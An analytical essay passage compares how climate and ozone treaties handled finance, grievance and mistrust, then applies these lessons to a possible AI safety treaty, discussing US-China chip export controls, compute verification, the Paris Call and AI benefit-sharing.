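The 1992 climate convention is based on common but differentiated responsibilities, the rule that all states must act but those that are richer and more responsible for climate change must do more. It listed the industrial countries that had to take the lead in cutting emissions and, in a shorter list, those that also had to pay. Like the ozone treaty, it committed the paying countries to cover the "agreed full incremental costs" of developing countries' measures. It also said that how much developing countries did would depend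 on whether rich countries kept their promises on money and technology. But it did not set an amount or a formula for dividing the cost.

The United States objected to the division between rich and developing countries before that division had led to any binding limits. In July 1997, less than five months before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed this division. President Clinton never asked the Senate to approve Kyoto. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, complaining that it exempted 80 per cent of the world and would harm the American economy.

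The Senate's 2022 vote on the Kigali Amendment gives some idea of whether senators objected more to unfairness or to cost. They approved it by 69 votes to 27, even though it gives developing countries more time to make cuts and entitles them to payments. But unlike Kyoto, it requires all its members to make cuts eventually, and American manufacturers supported it because they sold the new refrigerants. The Senate could evidently accept different duties for rich and poor countries when the cost was low, but it also declared that China should no longer count as a developing country.

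China is a problem for any scheme based on the 1992 lists. It is now the world's largest emitter and much richer than it was then, but it still has no duty to pay. Rich countries regard this as unfair. Developing countries suspect that rich countries want to change the lists to avoid paying what they already owe.

### The $100 billion promise

At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, rich countries offered to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020 if those countries took meaningful action and were open about it. Negotiators did not base this sum on an estimate of need, and they did not specify how much each donor owed or what share had to be public money.

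Some governments saw the offer as a bribe. Tuvalu's delegate said his country was being offered "30 pieces of silver to betray our people and our future". In 2010 the United States withheld about $3 million in climate aid from Bolivia and $2.5 million from Ecuador after they refused to endorse the Copenhagen deal. Both countries lost aid by refusing, but the sums were small and both governments disagreed with Washington about much else.

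By official figures, donors provided $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021, falling short of the $100 billion annual target by about $27 billion over the two years. They passed the target in 2022 with $115.9 billion and reached $136.7 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). From 2022 to 2024, they exceeded it by about $85 billion in total. If recipients cared only about the total, the later money would have more than made up for the earlier shortfall.

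Many recipients do not accept the total, however. It counts a $100 million loan the same as a $100 million grant, although the borrower has to repay the loan. Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* attributes the recent growth to development banks and private investors, not to more direct government funding. Low-income countries received only 7 per cent of the 2024 total, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*.

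The official figures also mostly count commitments rather than payments. *The Climate Finance Files* (Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz, 2026) traced $60.4 billion that rich countries had paid in 2024, compared with an official figure of $101.6 billion for public finance. Between $13 billion and $16 billion of the difference is not yet due, because projects take years to complete, and another $11.9 billion does not appear in the providers' own project records. Recipients that cannot tell whether money is delayed or missing have reason to doubt the next promise.

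### The $300 billion goal

At the 2024 UN climate conference in Baku, countries set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035, with rich countries taking the lead. They also called for $1.3 trillion a year from all public and private sources. India's delegate objected as soon as the chair declared the deal adopted, and called it an "optical illusion".

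The goal is less generous than it looks. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, $300 billion in 2035 will be worth about $217 billion in 2024 prices, 59 per cent more than the official total for 2024. Donors can also draw on a wider range of sources than before. Like the previous goal, the new goal does not specify how much each country must pay.

Donors have already become less willing to commit themselves. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, found that governments had pledged about $12 billion a year in public climate finance for the next few years, down from around $40 billion. Most of the earlier pledges expired in 2025. Only five countries have made new ones, and Britain is the only major donor among them. Germany, France and Japan may still spend money they have not pledged, but poorer countries cannot plan around it.

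### Does it matter whether a payment is called compensation?

The finance goals are meant to help countries cut emissions and adapt. "Loss and damage" is the harm that climate change causes despite these efforts, such as the flooding of an island. Money for loss and damage is the form of climate finance closest to compensation, because it pays for harm that the donors helped to cause.

In 1991 Vanuatu proposed, on behalf of small island states, an insurance pool to compensate countries for rising seas. The proposal set each industrial country's contribution by a formula based on its income and emissions, which later climate finance lacked. Industrial countries did not accept it.

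Rich countries agreed to an article on loss and damage in the 2015 Paris Agreement only with a statement, in the decision adopting the agreement, that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". The American envoy, Todd Stern, had said the United States could not accept liability and compensation. Several Pacific island states, including Tuvalu and Vanuatu, joined the agreement but declared that they were not giving up any rights under international law. They wanted to keep their claim but did not make its recognition a condition of joining.

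Countries agreed to create a loss and damage fund in 2022 and opened it in 2023, again stating that it did not involve liability or compensation. Developing countries hold 14 of the 26 seats on its board, but contributions are voluntary, and by 2025 donors had pledged less than $1 billion. Carbon Brief estimates that a $20 million claim by Nepal would cover only 0.7 per cent of the cost of the country's floods (linked in *COP31*, 2026).

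A donor government could have a financial reason to avoid the word "compensation", even if it felt no hostility towards the recipients. Suppose it is willing to pay $10 billion, but calling the payment compensation would add one percentage point to the chance that it later has to pay $1 trillion. Using the word would add $10 billion to the expected cost, doubling it.

The International Court of Justice made this risk look more serious in July 2025. In a unanimous advisory opinion, which Vanuatu had campaigned for, the court said states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that breaches this duty may owe compensation if its wrongful conduct has a sufficiently direct and certain link to the damage. That link is hard to prove when many countries have contributed to the warming, and the opinion is not binding. But the duty also exists under customary law, which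 applies to states outside the climate treaties, so leaving a treaty does not remove the risk of being sued.

Excluding liability may have kept some donors in the Paris Agreement, as Posner and Weisbach's argument would suggest, but it did not keep the United States in. In 2017 President Trump called the agreement "very unfair, at the highest level" to his country, and complained about the cost of climate aid and the freedom the agreement left China. In his 2025 order for a second withdrawal, he said that climate agreements sent money to countries that "do not require, or merit, financial assistance". These complaints were about ordinary aid and burden-sharing, so avoiding the word "compensation" did not prevent them.

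Recipient states argued over the word "compensation" for decades but joined agreements that left it out, which suggests that they value recognition, but usually not enough to refuse to join without it. A survey experiment could test this more directly in both donor and recipient countries. Researchers would describe the same payment as aid, investment or compensation and ask people whether they would support the treaty.

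### After Antalya and the American withdrawals

The 2026 climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November without agreement on its main political text. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the final draft, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance. Developing countries also complained that members had not agreed on a proposed $120 billion target for climate adaptation. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had warned that even tripling adaptation funding would meet less than a third of vulnerable countries' needs, according to Global Issues' *COP31* (2026).

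The states with the strongest complaints about money apparently did not block the draft Antalya pact at COP 31. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that many developing countries would have accepted it despite its weakness on finance. Their publisher, the advocacy group Third World Network, blames the EU, but Carbon Brief also names the EU and Britain among those that rejected the draft. Similarly, states that had complained for years did not cause the final deadlock at the 2026 nuclear review.

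Many developing countries had earlier opposed any mention of a plan to move away from fossil fuels. Some did not want signals that would hurt their economies, and one also called Europe's position hypocritical because Europe was buying gas from Africa. An oil exporter would have reason to oppose the plan even if rich countries had paid all the money they had promised, so the dispute is weak evidence that broken promises of finance blocked a deal on fossil fuels.

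Members did agree on some smaller matters, continuing a work programme on climate finance and creating a platform to help the least developed countries carry out their adaptation plans, according to *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* by the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell (2026). The failed draft had restated the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, with the added words about "different national circumstances" that negotiators accepted in Lima in 2014.

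The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, having rejoined in February 2021 after its first withdrawal, according to Harvard EELP, an environmental law programme. It is also leaving the 1992 climate convention, with effect from 27 February 2027. No other country has ever announced that it would leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. Just Security reports that the White House said many of the bodies the country was leaving "promote radical climate policies".

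The most important state to leave the climate treaties has been a donor. Aggrieved recipients have stayed, partly because the treaties require little of them and offer some money. Finance may affect how much recipients do more than whether they remain members. Many developing countries publish two emissions targets, one they pledge to meet on their own and a stricter one that depends on foreign support. If the support does not come, they can miss the stricter target without breaking a promise.

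### What made the ozone payments work

| | Ozone fund | Climate finance |
|---|---|---|
| Size relative to cost | Meant to cover the full extra cost of complying | $300 billion a year by 2035, within a wider goal of $1.3 trillion |
| Who pays how much | Rich countries, by the UN budget scale | No agreed division among donors |
| Control | Equal numbers of rich and developing countries | Shared in the UN funds, but donors, banks and investors control most of the money |
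| Delivery | New budget every three years, based on an estimate of need | First goal met two years late, counting mostly commitments |

The ozone and climate systems differ on every feature in the table, so comparing them cannot show which feature mattered most. Within the climate system, the Green Climate Fund, which countries agreed to create in 2010, offers a little more evidence. Its board gives rich and developing countries 12 seats each, much as the ozone fund's committee does. Countries still disagree over climate finance, so shared control is evidently not enough when most of the money goes through other channels.

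A funding formula helps recipients only if it raises enough money to cover a good part of their costs. The Adaptation Fund, in which developing countries hold most of the seats, received 2 per cent of the credits from a Kyoto scheme that paid for emission cuts in developing countries, so this income did not depend on donors' goodwill. But the price of the credits collapsed after 2011, and the levy raised only about $200 million in all.

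The most important difference therefore seems to be how much of developing countries' costs the money could cover. The ozone fund could pay most of those costs because they were so small. Its rules also made the promise easier to believe, since each donor knew its share and a shortfall would become obvious within three years. The first climate goal was not due for 11 years, and by then many of the leaders who had made the promise were out of office.

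Countries have quarrelled over ozone finance. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, down from $965 million for the previous three years. Only $360 million of this is new money; the other $335 million was carried over. allAfrica reports that the expert panel had estimated a need of between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, so the budget covers between 41 and 57 per cent of it. Many delegates said the sum did not match their needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). EIA, an environmental campaign group, reports that the United States had argued in 2025 that the previous budget was too high. The carried-over money gives that argument some support, but money can also go unspent because countries lack the staff to prepare projects.

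### How the three views explain the contrast

On the view that inequality breeds mistrust, the ozone fund worked because rich countries accepted responsibility and gave developing countries an equal say. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* notes that members generally regard the treaty as fair, partly because of its fund. Climate donors, by contrast, broke a promise and confirmed what many governments already suspected. This view explains why meeting the $100 billion target late did not settle the dispute, but not why India joined the ozone treaty with its objections unresolved, or why countries that complained about finance were ready to accept the Antalya text.

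The view that states' interests decide whether they cooperate explains more of the contrast. Rich countries could protect themselves from a serious danger at little cost, and developing countries were better off taking the money than losing trade. In climate policy the costs are far higher, and no general trade penalty deters states from staying out. On this view, the quarrel over finance is mostly hard bargaining. But a state concerned only with money would have had little reason to fight over the word "compensation" for three decades, unless it expected the word to help it win larger payments later.

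Fear of being cheated best explains the design of the ozone fund. Donors paid for specific projects and could check the results, while developing countries could cite missing money as a reason for not complying, so each side risked a limited amount at a time. Climate finance gives neither side much assurance, because recipients cannot easily trace the money and donors cannot easily tell what it has achieved. Better accounting would help, but it would not stop a new government from cancelling its predecessor's promises, as has happened in the United States.

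The smaller ozone budget will test whether developing countries' cooperation depends on payment. If they slow their HFC cuts between 2027 and 2029 roughly in proportion to the missing money, cost and capacity would be enough to explain the delay. If they also refuse cheap measures that need no funding, resentment or mistrust would be a more likely explanation. If they meet their targets anyway, the payments may have mattered mainly for getting them to join, and cheap substitutes for HFCs may now be the main reason they comply.

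## Grievance and mistrust in talks on an AI treaty

There is no binding global treaty on catastrophic AI risk. The Council of Europe opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The evidence on how grievance and mistrust affect AI treaties therefore consists of governments' positions and proposals. Nobody can yet check whether aggrieved states join less often, cheat more or leave sooner.

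The United States and China build the most advanced systems, and each has reason to fear that a limit would let the other get ahead. Most other countries build no such systems, and many complain that they have little say in the rules and little access to computing power. Solving one of these problems might not help solve the other.

### Chips, models and the fear of falling behind

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in order to keep its lead, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Chinese companies have got around the ban by renting computing power from data centres in other countries.

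On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this route. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, can supply. Data centres that already provide this much must get a licence within 90 days.

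The US rule on remote access to advanced semiconductors took effect on 19 November, the day President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry had already said that the rule departed from a consensus between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). These complaints express mistrust as well as grievance, because a government that thinks its rival has broken an informal understanding has less reason to rely on a formal agreement.

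In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls, which would ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Chan reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) that the restrictions could cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The draft would still let foreigners use Chinese models over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

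The US and China each describe their own controls as defensive. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says its rule only stops companies from evading existing restrictions. China says its draft controls are routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). This is a typical case of the security dilemma Jervis described.

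The chip controls also make it harder to agree on a fair limit. Suppose the largest American training run uses 100 units of computing power and the largest Chinese one uses 40. A common ceiling of 100 would stop American growth while letting China catch up. A freeze at current levels would preserve a lead that the controls helped create, and China could object to that much as the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan. Either government could call the limit that suits its rival unfair, even if it rejected that limit only out of self-interest.

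Relaxing the chip controls to reassure China would meet two of Roberts and Parks's tests for a costly signal, because China could see the chips arrive and the United States could not take them back. But since it could not take them back, the United States would lose more if China later cheated. The signal might also be weak, because American companies want to sell the chips anyway and Beijing could attribute the concession to commercial pressure.

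So far, resentment over technology has not stopped the United States and China from talking about AI safety. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Three days after the chip rule came out, Xi called in Shenzhen for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The leaders also agreed that humans should control major military decisions involving AI, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. None of these steps requires much of either country, so they provide little evidence about whether the grievance would block a demanding treaty.

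### What inspectors could and could not check

Many proposals for a strict treaty would limit how much computing power developers can use to train a model. Advanced chips are easier to count than software, and only a few manufacturers make them. The table lists the main ways to check compliance with such a treaty.

| Method | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Smuggled chips and those sold before tracking began |
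| Satellite images and electricity use | Where large data centres are | What they are computing |
| Inspecting data centres and their records | Whether a declared site has run a forbidden training job | Undeclared sites and well-forged records |
| Testing finished models | Dangerous abilities in the models a state submits | Models it keeps hidden |
| A channel for reporting incidents | Accidents that a government admits | Accidents that it conceals |

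The threshold in the American chip rule gives an idea of how small a site inspectors would need to find. Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A data centre just below the rule's threshold can perform up to about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 per cent of that speed, it would take ten and a half years to reach the treaty's limit. Twenty such sites working together would take about six months. The rule counts linked data centres together when applying its threshold.

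Progress in software would make hiding easier. If better methods achieved the same result with a tenth of the computing power, one small site could do in about a year what now takes ten years. Inspectors would then have to look for much smaller sites, or members would have to keep lowering the limit.

Inspection lowers the trust a state needs by reducing what it loses if the other side cheats. With AI, much of that loss would come from the other side's head start. If nobody notices a forbidden 180-day training run until it ends, the honest side starts 180 days behind. If inspectors find it after 30 days, the honest side is only 30 days behind, provided it can restart its own work at once. But keeping chips ready for a restart would also make it easier for either state to leave the treaty.

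Inspectors might also learn commercial and military secrets, so a state could fear inspections, as Iran does. Counting chips could not verify the promise about military decisions, because a weapon that waits for human approval may look identical to one that does not, and its owner could change the software within minutes.

### Complaints from everyone else

The other relationship is between these two powers and the countries that depend on their technology. In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all its members. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before (allAfrica, 2026).

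In November, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Mottley complained that small states often have no chance to influence rules that affect them. The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) reports that Sebastian Bastian, a minister in the Bahamas, said in September that access to AI will mean little to countries that lack the capacity to use it.

The UN's scientific panel on AI found that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. This is unfair, and it is also a safety problem, because a country that cannot test a model in its own languages may not find out how unsafe the model is until people are using it.

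Unlike the climate grievances, these complaints mostly concern the future. Few countries can point to a large harm that AI has already done to them, so they have mainly asked for a voice, computing power and training. Mottley, however, came close to asking for compensation. When an interviewer asked whether an AI company should pay if one of its systems hacked a bank in Barbados, she said yes. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign model in an emergency.

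Such rules may be easier to agree on before anyone knows who will be hurt, as the bargaining experiment by Babcock and colleagues suggests. But governments can already guess that most of the companies held liable would be American or Chinese.

### The Paris Call and the search for a global framework

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration by governments and AI companies. The first signers were six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

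The declaration remains open to new signers. A version that Government.nl published the next day, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as signers. Two weeks later Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed.

Participation grew quickly, but the commitments are shallow. Companies promise to be able to shut down their models, including during training, and to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies will work on common evaluation methods and share information about serious incidents. Stanciuc notes that the commitments include no shared limits on risk. Under the text, laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but there is no rule for who would pay.

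On 23 November Guterres urged countries to develop a more ambitious framework within a year and to include independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The framework would set common safety measures and testing methods, and help every country apply them. The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common ways to verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

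The main refusal so far has come from the United States, which has the most to give up. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His motive seems to be protecting an advantage more than grievance. China has called for cooperation but has not signed the Paris Call either. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain could use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to lead on common safeguards, but would need the support of both the United States and China.

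### What would leading states share, and for what?

In the pandemic talks, countries that supply viruses want some of the resulting vaccines. There is no such clear exchange in AI, because most countries supply little that developers could not get elsewhere. They could instead admit inspectors, stop smugglers from sending chips abroad and promise not to build or host dangerous systems. In return, leading states could give them money, computing power, access to models or the models themselves. People often call this AI benefit-sharing, but under the definitions used for other treaties it would be a side payment. The arrangement resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of civil nuclear technology.

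The proposals at Bridgetown are closer to aid than to an exchange. Xinhua reports that the summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Participants suggested that governments, businesses and philanthropies create shared regional pools of AI chips, so that every country has a basic level of computing power. The published accounts mention no limits on AI that recipients would have to accept in return.

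The main objection to sharing is that it could spread the danger. How much it would do so depends on what states share:

- **Access over the internet** is the easiest to control, because the company can watch for misuse and cut off a user. But the recipient then depends on the company and its government.
- **A copy of the model** gives the recipient much more independence. Nobody can recall the copy, however, and users may be able to remove its safeguards, a risk that the Paris Call acknowledges.
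- **Chips** let a country build and run its own models, including dangerous ones if nobody checks how it uses them.

The safest kinds of sharing therefore leave recipients most dependent, and that dependence is part of what they resent. Indonesia's health minister refused free vaccine for a similar reason. Regional pools of chips that are open to inspection might be a compromise, but some dependence would remain. For example, under the November rule, a pool run by a local organisation in Indonesia or Brazil would need an American licence for its advanced chips.

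Sharing makes the world safer only if the restraint it encourages reduces risk by more than misuse adds. Suppose each of 20 countries has a 1 per cent chance a year of hosting a dangerous project. The chance that at least one does is then about 18 per cent a year. If sharing cuts the risk in each country to 0.2 per cent but adds a 0.5 per cent risk that the country misuses what it received, the total falls to about 13 per cent. If the added risk of misuse is 1 per cent, the total rises to about 21 per cent.

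### Could a few leading states ignore the rest?

Guterres says the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a few companies. If only a few states can build the most dangerous systems, a treaty among them could remove most of the risk without the difficulties of negotiating with more than 190 governments. Barrett's work suggests that threats to retaliate are also more believable in a small group. Albin and Druckman found that fair procedures did not help in small environmental negotiations, which also favors a small group.

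One counterargument is that leading states cannot enforce an AI treaty alone. An American rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because US officials consider them likely routes for chips to reach China. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, over suspicions that it diverted Nvidia chips to China. American officials checked its premises with Singapore's police. Without Singapore's consent, they would have had to rely on the company's records and information from Nvidia.

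The United States cannot control the supply of advanced chips by itself. Taiwan makes most of them, and Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the machines needed to produce them. Some US lawmakers therefore want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions.

Objections from these countries can also have some effect. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have sorted all countries into tiers for access to AI chips. Four months later, after protests from industry and from American partners and allies, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry's protests may have mattered more, so this is weak evidence of the allies' influence. The November 2026 rule created a new reason to complain by exempting many sales to American companies in the five countries. A Malaysian company may need a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia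 can buy without one.

States outside the two leading powers also have some leverage over companies. Macron wants to make market access conditional on agreeing to the Paris Call's principles. If enough large economies did this, Google and Meta would have a commercial reason to accept the principles even if the United States stayed out. Like the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty, this condition would make refusal expensive whether or not anyone felt wronged.

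A small or poor state has much less power to obstruct. If it refused to recognise the rules, the leading states could refuse to sell it chips, and it could not train an advanced model without them. Countries that host data centres also have reason to cooperate, because they want to keep buying chips. As far as the public record shows, none of the five countries has yet refused out of resentment to help enforce the American rules.

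A treaty between the United States and China could therefore probably start without most other countries, as long as the main chip suppliers and data-centre hosts cooperated. Leaving the others out for long would be harder. If training a dangerous model takes a tenth as much computing power in a few years, many more states will be able to build one or host someone who can. The United States and China would then be asking those states to accept rules they had no part in writing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that most might accept unequal rules anyway, but it offered them the prospect of neighbours without nuclear weapons, and an AI treaty might not offer them anything as valuable.
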